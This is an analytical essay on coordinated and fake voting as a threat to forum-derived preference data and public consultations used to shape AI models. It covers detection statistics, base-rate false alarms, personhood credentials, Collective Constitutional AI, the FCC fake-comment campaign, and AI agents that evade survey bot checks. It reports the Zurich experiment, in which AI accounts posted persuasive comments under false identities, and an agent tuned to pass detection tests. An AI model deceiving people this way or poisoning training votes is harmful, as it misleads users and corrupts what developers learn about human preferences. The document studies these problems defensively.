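Timing is harder to compare with chance, because independent people also act at the same moment when a post goes viral. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, tested four definitions of chance on 26 influence campaigns that platforms had identified. For each campaign, they built separate networks for seven kinds of action, such as reposting or using a hashtag. When they assumed only that people act at random times within the period covered, the signal looked strong enough for easy detection in 84% of the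 networks. When they took each item's burst of attention as given, the figure fell to 36%, and half the networks showed no signal. Taking the bursts as given is fairer to people who react to the same news, but it can also make real coordination look like chance.

They also worked out how group size affects detection. They turn each pair's p-value into a score, $-\ln p - 1$, which averages zero for independent accounts. One fast test can detect that a group of $k$ coordinated accounts exists among $n$ accounts if the average score within the group exceeds

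$$\frac{\sqrt{n}}{k-1}$$

To detect 100 coordinated accounts among 10,000, their average score must be about 1, or a typical p-value of about 0.14. For 21 accounts, it must be about 5, or a typical p-value of about 0.0025. A search through every possible group of 21 could in principle detect them at an average score of about 1.1, but no computer could finish it. These numbers are rough because the formula assumes a very large population and a single uniform group, but they suggest why the small groups that can reverse a close vote are also the hardest to detect.

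Investigators should be cautious about network diagrams, because the search procedures found a group denser than chance in almost every network, whether or not that group was the campaign. Under the first definition of chance, six networks fell below the theoretical limit of detection. The procedures still found significantly dense groups in all six, but none of those groups matched the campaign better than a random selection of accounts would have.

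### Account histories and wording

Other methods use an account's past activity. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) describes one that classifies an account by the pattern of changes in its actions and content over time. It needs at least two measured changes per account, so it cannot classify an account that someone registers, votes with and then abandons.

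Facebook also ranks accounts by their friendships, on the theory that fake accounts have few real friends. Cao and colleagues found that many of the malicious accounts SynchroTrap detected ranked near the bottom, but some ranked in the middle or at the top because attackers had hijacked accounts with real friends. Jacobs reports in *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts* that the moderators of r/biohackers, the supplements forum that banned new posts about peptides, describe a similar problem with "warmed up" profiles whose posting histories look ordinary.

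The text that accounts post can also reveal coordination. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) lists copied text among the simplest and most persistent tactics in astroturfing. More elaborate methods look for similar meaning or repeated rhetoric in messages with different wording. These methods help detect coordinated votes only when the voting accounts also write comments.

### When most alarms are false

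Suppose a forum has 10,000 accounts, of which 100 are coordinated. A detector catches 95% of the coordinated accounts and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It flags 95 coordinated accounts and 198 others, so only 32% of the flagged accounts are coordinated.

This happens because innocent accounts are so much more common. If a share $\pi$ of accounts are coordinated, and the detector catches a share $s$ of them and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the guilty share of the flagged accounts is

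$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

| Coordinated accounts among 10,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Guilty share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 199.8 | 4.5% |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% |

The forum would have to cut its rate of wrongful flags from 2% to about 0.1% for 90% of flags to be correct when 100 accounts are coordinated. A second check would also help. If it had the same error rates as the first detector and its mistakes were independent, about 90 coordinated accounts and 4 innocent ones would be flagged by both. But two methods that rely on timing will tend to make the same mistakes.

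The harm from false alarms depends on what is done with the flagged accounts. If the forum bans them all, it expels 198 innocent people. If a developer leaves their votes out of a training set, it loses 2% of the honest votes and removes 95% of the false ones, which seems worthwhile unless the lost honest votes come mostly from one group. That can happen because a detector that looks for similarity is most likely to wrongly flag honest people who vote alike. If all 198 came from a close-knit community of 400 members, the developer would exclude about half of that community, and the remaining votes would give a biased picture of what the forum's users want.

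### Test data without the campaigns that escaped

The example assumes that somebody knows which accounts are guilty, which is rarely true in real evaluations. Beutel and colleagues wrote that there is "no ground truth" about whether an individual Like is legitimate, so they investigated 22 randomly chosen clusters by hand and concluded that deceit had produced the Likes in all of them. This is evidence that the detector is accurate when it flags a cluster, but it doesn't show how many campaigns the detector missed.

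Most academic studies use lists of accounts that platforms have already removed and attributed to a campaign. *TrollMagnifier*, which concerns state-sponsored trolls on Reddit, notes that such disclosures helped researchers study the operations of 2014 to 2018. A detector that scores well on these lists is good at finding the kind of account that platforms already catch. The lists omit campaigns that nobody caught. Accounts from those campaigns may be among the ones presumed innocent, in which case correctly flagging them lowers a detector's score.

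Even with these lists, results vary widely. For nine campaigns, Silva and colleagues ranked accounts by how suspicious they looked and measured how often a campaign account ranked above an ordinary one, where guessing would give 50%. Their best method averaged about 75%. It was almost perfect on a Venezuelan campaign and reached 97% on the Cuban one, but only 34% on one of the Iranian campaigns.

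They could also score only accounts with enough activity. Of roughly 9,800 campaign accounts, about 4,900 passed the filters, and the rest left too little evidence for the test. About 5,000 ordinary accounts also passed, so campaign accounts made up about half of those tested, compared with 1% in the example above. The share of correct alarms in such a test is therefore a poor estimate of the share a forum should expect.

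Iannucci and colleagues report the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of coordinated accounts found. The detector in the base-rate example would score 0.48. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) earlier compared 20 methods on the same 26 campaigns, and the best had a median F1 of 0.39. The method from Iannucci and colleagues had a median of 0.40 across all kinds of action and 0.62 for reposts, its best case. But they gave it the number of campaign accounts to look for, which no forum would know. When they combined all seven kinds of action, typically only 4% to 22% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign, depending on how they defined chance.

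The cruder definitions of chance also gave the best results. Iannucci and colleagues take this as a warning about the data, since it means the campaign accounts weren't hiding among ordinary patterns of activity. The platforms may never have caught the accounts that hid better. Researchers also sampled the ordinary accounts with at most 100 posts each, which may have made the two groups artificially easy to separate.

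One alternative is to plant the attacks, so that researchers know exactly which accounts are guilty. Beutel and colleagues added 20 artificial attacks to a synthetic network. A single run of CopyCatch found nearly all the members of the larger attacks and wrongly flagged nobody, but it had trouble with attacks that barely met its definition of lockstep. *TeleTwin* (2026) applies the same idea to campaigns run by language models, using a simulation of the messaging service Telegram. The limitation of planted attacks is that the guilty accounts behave only as the researchers imagined they would.

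### Hidden campaigns and open organising

Even a moderator with a perfect measure of coordination couldn't tell from it whether anyone had done anything wrong. Pacheco and colleagues say their method can't determine intent or authenticity. The largest group they found on one day before the 2018 US elections was 404 accounts posting through an app that called for stricter gun control. Two accounts in the same results were sharing a list of candidates endorsed by an animal-welfare group. In two of the three cases where they could check, most of the coordinated accounts behaved like humans rather than bots.

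The voting record doesn't show whether a campaign concealed its organiser. A trade union that publicly asks 300 members to vote at lunchtime will produce the same burst of votes as a company that privately pays 300 people to do so. Records of devices and internet addresses can help reveal one person using many accounts, though people in the same office or university also share addresses.

Hijacked accounts also make coordinated votes harder to detect. Of the 22 clusters that Beutel and colleagues investigated, only five came from fake accounts. In most of the others, malicious browser extensions had cast Likes from real people's accounts. The owners may have used their accounts honestly every day, but they had not chosen to cast these votes.

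The r/biohackers moderators must make such judgements with very little evidence. One told 404 Media, according to Jacobs, that spotting the campaigns is mostly pattern recognition and that "the over-moderation risk is very real". Some of the suspicious participants are real people whom companies pay or reward. Moving peptides and hormone therapy into weekly threads spared the moderators from deciding who was lying, but it also restricted honest members.

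A milder response is to leave the accounts alone and reduce the weight of votes that arrive together. This avoids accusing anyone, but it penalises groups that organise openly. If a developer counted the union's 300 votes as one, it would discard the views of 299 people who were entitled to express them. If it counted all 300 at full weight, it would have to do the same for any campaign that it couldn't prove was fake. The developer can't tell from the data which mistake is worse, because that depends on whether it wants to know what a typical user prefers or what people care enough about to organise for.

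### Accounts run by AI

*TeleTwin* notes that earlier spam campaigns could be detected because they pushed the same content at the same time, and that language models now make such surface signals easy to avoid. Language models could also reduce some of the pressures that, according to Cao and colleagues, led attackers to act together, such as the labour of maintaining accounts. But a group must still support the same items to promote them, so the accounts' votes may remain useful for detection longer than their writing.

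The best-known field test took place on r/changemyview, a subreddit where people invite others to change their minds. In April 2025 its moderators disclosed that researchers from the University of Zurich had secretly posted more than a thousand comments written by language models over several months. Some accounts used false identities, including that of a sexual-assault survivor. For some comments, another model first guessed the target's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts.

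On r/changemyview, people award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, so a delta is an unusually strong signal of acceptance. According to the researchers' draft, the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate, and no user voiced a suspicion that an AI wrote them. Reddit said it had detected many of the accounts itself. The draft was never peer reviewed, and the researchers decided not to publish it after the protests.

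The moderators objected that nobody had consented, that the subreddit's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and that people who had come to debate in good faith had been deceived about painful subjects. The researchers replied that the risk was serious and that people would behave differently if they knew about the test. Their argument has some merit as a point about method, but an experimenter can't consent on behalf of strangers, and other researchers have shown that simulations can answer at least part of the question. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning.

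The experiment measured whether individual AI comments could win approval from real people. It didn't test whether AI accounts could vote together without detection.

In a 2026 policy article in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues warn of swarms of AI agents that keep consistent identities for months, divide up the work, adapt to people's reactions, and create a false impression of consensus with little human supervision. They recommend continuous monitoring for suspicious coordination and stronger proof of where content comes from. They base their forecast on what the components can already do, and don't measure how common such swarms are or how often current detectors would miss them. The forecast seems plausible, but so far the public evidence about AI accounts concerns persuasion much more than votes.

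### Checking that a voter is a person

If a site can no longer tell people from programs by their behaviour, it can ask for proof that a person runs the account. In 2026 Reddit announced that accounts showing signs of automation would have to confirm that a human was behind them. Most users don't have to do this, and Reddit says it wants to confirm that there is a person without identifying them.

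Using such a check only on suspicious accounts makes the base-rate problem less harmful. In the earlier example, the 198 innocent people would face an inconvenience instead of a ban. But some attackers still get through. Accounts flagged by SynchroTrap had to solve CAPTCHAs or respond to text messages, and between 5% and 15% of them were caught again, some because the attackers or the accounts' owners had passed these checks. The owner of a hijacked account is a real person, so they can pass any test that only checks whether the user is human.

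Checking that a user is human also doesn't show that they have only one account. The resident with forty accounts could pass the check forty times. To prevent this, a site needs a stronger form of proof of personhood that limits each person to one credential. Douceur's argument about Sybil accounts implies that a trusted authority must issue these credentials.

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed a version in 2024 called personhood credentials. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that somebody is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. The holder can then use cryptography to prove this to a website without revealing a name, and has a different pseudonym on every site so that sites can't combine their records. A forum could accept one vote per person without learning who anybody is.

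The design protects people's privacy from websites, but the issuer still has to examine them. World, which issues credentials after scanning people's irises, has faced this objection, and in 2024 Spain's data-protection authority ordered it to stop collecting such data there. People without identity papers, a suitable phone or a nearby office may be unable to enrol. Others may refuse because they don't trust the issuer or fear that a government will one day demand the link between their name and their posts. Those fears are likely to be strongest in places such as the eating-disorder forums that Gerard and Volkova studied, where people take part partly because they can be anonymous. A vote restricted to verified people could therefore exclude many of the members whose preferences a developer most needs to learn.

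Credentials also would not stop people from selling or lending their votes. A campaign would have to recruit another person for each additional vote instead of just opening another account, which is an improvement when one person can run forty accounts. But credentials would do little about companies that already recruit real people.

### What the platform sees and what the developer sees

A platform has nearly all the evidence about voters. It records which account cast each vote, when, from what address, and what else that account voted for. It can also act on old votes, as Facebook did when it invalidated earlier actions based on SynchroTrap's findings.

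A platform doesn't know how developers use its votes. It would have little reason to investigate five suspicious votes on a thread about pans, since few people will read the thread. But a developer who turns the thread into a preference pair knows that those five votes decide the label. The developer can also compare several websites and notice that unconnected forums all began to praise the same product in the same month. Each forum's own data would show only part of this pattern. Only the developer can retrain a reward model without certain pairs and measure what changes.

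Forum datasets usually include little information about how people voted. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, for instance, records each comment's posting time and score, but not who voted or when. Suppose one comment collects 15 upvotes over two days from people with little in common. Another collects ten in the same way and then five within a minute, from accounts that always vote together. Both comments have the same score in the dataset, so a developer can't tell from the scores which one received coordinated votes.

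A copy of the forum keeps any false votes that the platform removes later, so slow detection leaves more of them in the copy. SynchroTrap compared accounts over periods such as a week, so it couldn't flag some votes until days after they appeared. Downloading the scores again some weeks later would reveal some of these corrections. A comment that fell from 15 points to 10 might have lost five false upvotes, but five people might also have downvoted it.

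A platform could share more without revealing how anyone voted. For each comment, it could provide a score that excludes suspected votes, or the number of votes removed so far. Releasing individual records, as GitHub does with stars and X does with Community Notes ratings, lets outsiders check more, but votes on a forum about health or politics can reveal things that people would rather keep private. Per-comment figures would avoid most of that problem. A developer would need to have kept each comment's identifier to find the affected pairs and decide whether to retrain.

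## Public participation in setting how models behave

A developer that can't tell which forum votes are genuine can instead ask people directly. Since 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI have recruited members of the public to help decide how a chatbot should behave, and have used their answers to write rules for their models. A group that took control of such a process could gain a lot, because a rule can affect every answer a model gives on a subject, whereas a forum vote affects one preference pair. But people can read a rule and object to it, which they can't do with a label hidden among millions of others.

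### A constitution from a thousand Americans

In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a language model does much of the labelling that people do in ordinary RLHF. The developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, with entries such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". The model compares pairs of responses against these principles, and its choices become the preference labels. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, tested whether the public could write the constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the test.

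They recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company, PureSpectrum, to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They screened out people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The participants used Polis, an online tool in which people write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's. To discourage nonsense and repetition, the researchers made everyone vote on 30 statements before adding their own. The participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34 per person, which is actually the number of votes per statement.)

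The researchers removed statements that were repetitive, hateful, irrelevant or impossible to understand, which left 275. They chose among these with a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the voters into two groups, each made up of people who tended to vote alike, then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with would score 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own.

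Multiplying each group's share of agreement stops the larger group from winning alone. Huang and colleagues report 708 people in one group and 386 in the other, although these figures add up to more than 1,002. If everyone in the larger group and 40% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, the statement would have 79% support overall but score only 0.40.

The same rule makes it easy for a few people to block a popular statement. An average statement received at most 139 votes. Suppose 81 of 90 voters in the larger group and 44 of 49 in the smaller one agree with a statement, for a score of 0.81. Six newcomers who usually vote with the smaller group then disagree. Support in that group falls to 44 of 55, and the score drops to 0.72. The statement now falls below the cut-off for the constitution, although 86% of all voters still agree with it. By contrast, raising a statement with 70% support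 in both groups above the cut-off would take more than 130 extra votes.

There is no sign that anyone tried to manipulate the vote. Recruitment was probably the main protection, because all the participants came through PureSpectrum and outsiders couldn't vote. The 30-vote minimum also made planting statements more work, and the researchers merged similar statements so that nobody could give an idea extra weight by repeating it.

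The organisers still had a lot of influence. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. They rejected proposals that this kind of training couldn't implement, such as having the AI report illegal activity, and reworded the chosen statements as instructions. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that such decisions could make the constitution a less faithful record of what people wanted. They published the voting data so others could check.

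*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this objection by requiring more than a bare majority, but it protects only the groups that the software finds. If blind people made up 8% of each group and all of them opposed a rule that everyone else liked, the rule would still score 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.85, and pass comfortably.

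Huang and colleagues tested whether the public's rules made a difference by training two models that differed only in their constitutions, which shared about half their ideas. The two models scored almost the same on tests of knowledge and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, that model explained why scientists accept that the landing was real, while the other declined to answer. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution, so these results are indirect evidence that the votes shaped the model's behaviour.

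### OpenAI's rankings and the surveys of 2026

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked people to rank answers rather than write rules, so that it could compare the public's views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, all of whom could read English. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and explained each ranking. This produced roughly 5,000 to 20,000 rankings.

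A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposed changes through one automated process and one led by a researcher. Its internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest.

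OpenAI describes no identity checks, but a dishonest participant would have had little power because the company chose the prompts, generated the answers, interpreted the rankings and made the final decision. A group that got 50 members onto the panel might have shifted some rankings, but it could not have written or forced through a rule. OpenAI's control also makes it harder to claim that the public decided anything. The company did not ask participants whether its proposals matched what they meant, and it concedes that a process with many automated parts may not offer enough legitimacy.

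OpenAI has continued this work with *CoVal* (2026), in which Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues collected rubrics from the public, or explicit criteria for scoring answers to contested prompts. Scores based on the rubrics predicted rankings that had not been used to build them. Rubrics may also make manipulation easier to spot. A vote for an answer that mentions a brand of supplement looks like any other vote, but anyone who read a criterion that rewards mentioning the brand would find it odd.

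Anthropic's largest recent exercise is a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, about fifty times as many people as took part in the constitution experiment. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that 64% feared AI would cause job losses and 48% ranked curing diseases among their top three hopes for it. These results are much harder to turn into rules for a model than those of the constitution experiment, because they concern hopes and fears about AI in general.

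### Fake comments on net neutrality

None of these exercises threatened anyone's profits, so they don't show how well such methods would withstand a determined attack. A 2017 consultation by the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) did have large commercial stakes. The FCC was considering repealing net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies more for faster delivery. Anyone could comment, and the FCC received more than 22 million comments. In May 2021, the New York Attorney General's office reported that nearly 18 million of them were fake.

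Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, an Associated Press article, gives the main sources.

| Source of the fake comments | Position | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign funded by Broadband for America | Repeal the rules | More than 8.5 million |
| A 19-year-old in California | Keep the rules | More than 7.7 million |
| Unidentified | Keep the rules | More than 1.6 million |

Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on the comments, or about 49 cents each. According to internal documents that the Attorney General's office obtained, the organisers wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The campaign hired lead generators, companies that collect people's details for marketing. They copied names and addresses they already had and claimed the people had agreed to join. One of them used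 details stolen in a data breach.

Fake comments in favour of keeping the net neutrality rules outnumbered those in favour of repeal by about 800,000, but the FCC repealed the rules anyway. US agencies must consider public comments, as Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) explains, but they don't have to follow the majority, so it is impossible to tell from the totals whether the fake comments affected the decision. The fake comments far outnumbered the roughly four million genuine ones. A program that learned preferences by counting comments would have been easier to manipulate than the FCC, because it would have relied on the totals alone.

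The full account came about four years after the consultation. Journalists had found part of the story earlier, and BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”* cites the outlet's own 2019 investigation. Three lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million. The Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, and concluded that they had not broken New York law. It criticised the organisers for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's role. The repeal had taken effect before any of this came out.

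Schneier on Security's *AIs and Fake Comments* (2021) attributes the campaign's discovery to its crudeness and warns that AI can write convincing comments in huge numbers. Convincing fakes could still be exposed, though, because the people named as their authors can say they never wrote them.

### Whether survey respondents are people

Anthropic and OpenAI avoided this kind of flood by recruiting their participants. Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, questions how much protection recruitment gives. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), he built an AI agent that adopted an invented person's age, income, education and politics, and remembered its earlier answers. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, questions researchers include to catch careless people and simple bots.

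Westwood then analyzed seven national polls, averaging about 1,600 respondents each, from the last week of the 2024 US presidential election. Adding 10 to 52 false respondents to a poll would have changed which candidate appeared to be ahead. These numbers are small because the candidates were almost tied. Giving the false leader a lead larger than the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 false respondents.

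This calculation leaves out the work of getting the agents into a poll. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that completing one survey is much easier than staying on a panel without being removed. Companies such as Prolific keep long-term records of each participant, check their devices and look for coordinated accounts, and Westwood didn't test his agent against any of these checks. They also object that he withheld his code, which prevents others from checking his results, although releasing it would have given fraudsters a working tool. PNAS, which published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, so they have an interest in the answer, but their distinction is sound. Such checks may not be common, though, since *How online studies must increase their defences against AI*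 describes most research platforms as requiring very little proof that a participant is human.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports on a study, funded by Prolific, that tried to measure how many survey respondents are AI. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Westwood told the site that nobody can verify these figures because Prolific has not given outside researchers its detection tool.

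Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, used inspectable tests to detect AI agents, and first tried them on 211 people who took the survey in person. Of these, 2.4% failed at least one of the five most effective tests. On Prolific, 6.0% did, a difference that was not statistically significant. The rate was 41.0% on Mechanical Turk and between 8.6% and 19.6% on five other platforms. Some who failed may have been people who looked up or pasted their answers. Either way, a developer's choice of survey platform could affect the results more than its choice of voting rule.

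Grace Zhang's group also asked independent experts to build agents that could escape detection. The tests caught all six agents whose designers knew nothing about the survey, but never caught a seventh, whose designer knew the tests in advance and could practise on them. The seventh agent cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that such agents couldn't earn money. That is reassuring about people who take surveys for the pay, but a campaign trying to change the result would expect to spend money. At $6.23 each, Westwood's 52 false respondents would cost about $324, plus whatever it took to get them onto the panel. Keeping the tests secret and changing them often, as Zhang's group recommends, would make such a campaign harder.

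Ordinary fraud may be a larger problem. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes networks of people who exchange advice on getting into paid surveys and trade the account numbers of Mechanical Turk workers. Genuine participants may also have a chatbot write their answers. In a pilot study on Prolific described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question, though some may have had innocent reasons. If a participant asks a chatbot how chatbots should behave and submits its answer, the developer will record a model's opinion as the public's.

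### Choosing who takes part and how to count

The best argument for open participation is that organisers can't know in advance whom a rule will affect. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 people has only about a 10% chance of including a patient. In an open consultation, any patient who hears about it can explain what a chatbot gets wrong, and one good explanation may be more useful than a thousand votes. However, the fake comments submitted to the FCC show why the vote totals from an open consultation shouldn't be trusted.

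An attacker can't sign up for a random sample, because neither the organisers nor the volunteers decide who votes. To expect 50 places in a sample of 1,000 adults, an attacker would need to control about 5% of all adults, or around 13 million people in the United States. In a Pew Research Center study, *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) describes polls that recruit offline by random sampling as generally immune to bogus respondents. Westwood likewise considers samples of random telephone numbers or addresses likely to be safe. Not every sample that researchers call representative has this protection. A company can choose volunteers from its panel whose stated ages and incomes match the population's perfectly, but some of them may have lied about both.

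The case for verified membership is that the people who have to live with a rule should write it. Members of an eating-disorder forum might want a chatbot that never mentions calories, even if most of the public would find that pointless. But identity checks can backfire. Mercer asked 11,114 respondents in an online poll for their names and addresses, so that Pew could match them to a register of American voters. Only 36% could be matched. Of those who refused to give their details, 3% answered yes to at least 10 of 15 yes-or-no questions, a suspicious pattern, compared with 12% of those who agreed. Restricting the poll to matched respondents raised the suspicious share from 7% to 12%, because it kept some fraudsters whose details matched a real voter and excluded many honest people who had kept theirs private.

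The case for bridging is strongest when one model serves people who disagree about a lot. A rule that only one side likes can't pass, however many supporters it has, so rival groups gain less from recruiting more voters. Bridging is a way of counting votes, so an organiser can combine it with any method of choosing the voters, as Anthropic did with its panel. Its weakness is that it favours rules nobody minds. A minority with an unusual need may never persuade both sides, and a handful of people can block a rule that nearly everyone wants.

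| Design | Cost of manipulation | Who is excluded | What remains open to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open participation | Low: about 49 cents a comment in 2017 | People who don't hear of it or have no time | False names, hired commenters, AI-written comments |
| Online panel matched to the population | Moderate: accounts, plus a few dollars per survey for the best AI agent | People who don't join panels, and most small minorities | False profiles, AI agents, paid participants |
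| Random sample recruited offline | Very high before selection | People who refuse, and most small minorities | Pressure on the people selected |
| Verified membership | The price of impersonating or recruiting each member | People who can't or won't prove who they are | Paid members, stolen identities, a dishonest issuer |
| Bridging | Depends on how the organiser chooses voters | Minorities whose needs others don't share | Accounts that only seem to disagree, and small groups that block rules |

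An organiser can manipulate the result under any of these designs by choosing the questions, because even a random sample can only vote on the proposals it is given. Publishing the rejected proposals with the reasons for rejecting them would at least let outsiders see what the organiser removed.

Voting is only one way to consult people. Huang and colleagues contrast social choice theory, which studies how to combine people's preferences by a formal rule, with the deliberative tradition, which puts more weight on discussion. Conitzer and colleagues argue for the formal approach in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024). Citizens' assemblies come from the deliberative tradition, and their members hear evidence and debate it before they decide. This takes much longer than a simple vote, but a random sample of people may need the time if they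 have to vote on questions about a disease that none of them has. Polis combines parts of both approaches, because participants propose statements and vote on them but don't debate them at length.

### When organised voting is legitimate

The theorem on collective action applies to both protests and fraud, so a developer needs other criteria to tell them apart. Three plausible ones are whether the organisers disclose the campaign, whether each person has only one vote, and whether the voters belong to the group the decision affects.

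Suppose a developer holds an open vote on how its chatbot should answer questions about a rare kidney disease. A patients' association publicly asks its 300 members to support a rule that the chatbot explain side effects in plain language. A group on another site, whose members believe most of these patients are exaggerating, openly arranges to vote for a rule that the chatbot discourage treatment. A drug company secretly pays 300 real patients to vote for a rule that the chatbot mention its product first.

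| | Patients' association | Hostile brigade | Paid campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers disclose the campaign | Yes | Yes | No |
| One person, one vote | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Voters belong to the affected group | Yes | No | Yes |

All three campaigns satisfy the rule of one person, one vote. The developer needs this rule to count votes, and the rule would have excluded nearly all of the Californian's 7.7 million comments. But it can't distinguish between campaigns that use real people with one account each.

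If disclosure rules revealed that the drug company had paid for the 300 votes, the developer could disregard them or ask other patients what they thought. But disclosure can't be enough, because the company would pass all three tests if it announced its payments, and few people would accept a vote that somebody had openly bought. Election laws generally allow campaigners to spend money on persuading voters but forbid them to pay for votes. A developer could adopt the same rule. The patients' association could then employ staff, print leaflets, and even accept a grant from the drug company if it disclosed the grant publicly, as long as nobody received money for voting a particular way.

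Only the membership test excludes the brigade, and it is the hardest to apply. Patients' relatives and doctors have a strong claim to belong to the affected group, and members of the brigade might say that their taxes help pay for the treatment. A general rule, such as how a chatbot should discuss politics, affects almost every user, so the test excludes almost nobody. It would not have helped the FCC much either, since every internet user had a stake in net neutrality. It works best for narrow questions where a mistake would hurt a small, identifiable group.

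The brigade's members have a reasonable claim to be heard, but turning up in greater numbers doesn't entitle them to outvote the patients. They could fairly say that they are real people with sincere opinions, and that a developer who ignores them is picking the answers it likes. If they have evidence that doctors overprescribe a treatment, the developer should read it.

The broadband industry's campaign fails on disclosure because it hid who was paying, and on one person, one vote because it used the names of people who had never agreed to take part. But the investigation didn't find that the companies had broken New York law. Developers who run consultations will therefore have to set stricter standards than the law does, and state them before voting starts so that they can't invent a reason to reject a result they dislike.

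A legitimate campaign can also be a poor measure of opinion. If 5,000 people have the kidney disease, the association's 300 members may be sicker or better informed than the rest, so the developer can't infer from their votes what the other 4,700 want.

One way round this is to separate proposing from voting. The developer could let anyone, including the association and the brigade, propose a rule and argue for it, provided they disclose who is paying them. The number of supporters behind a proposal would not count. A random sample of patients, which clinics could help to draw, would then read the arguments and vote. The brigade could try to persuade these patients but couldn't win by turning up in large numbers. The drug company would have to find and pay people after the draw, when the developer could watch for this.

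Anthropic's experiment had some of these features, since people wrote the proposals and voted on them, but the same panel did both and was not chosen at random. The full arrangement would be slow and expensive, so a developer might manage it for a few dozen rules that affect people's health or politics, but not for the 15 million pairs of answers that the Qwen team took from Stack Exchange.
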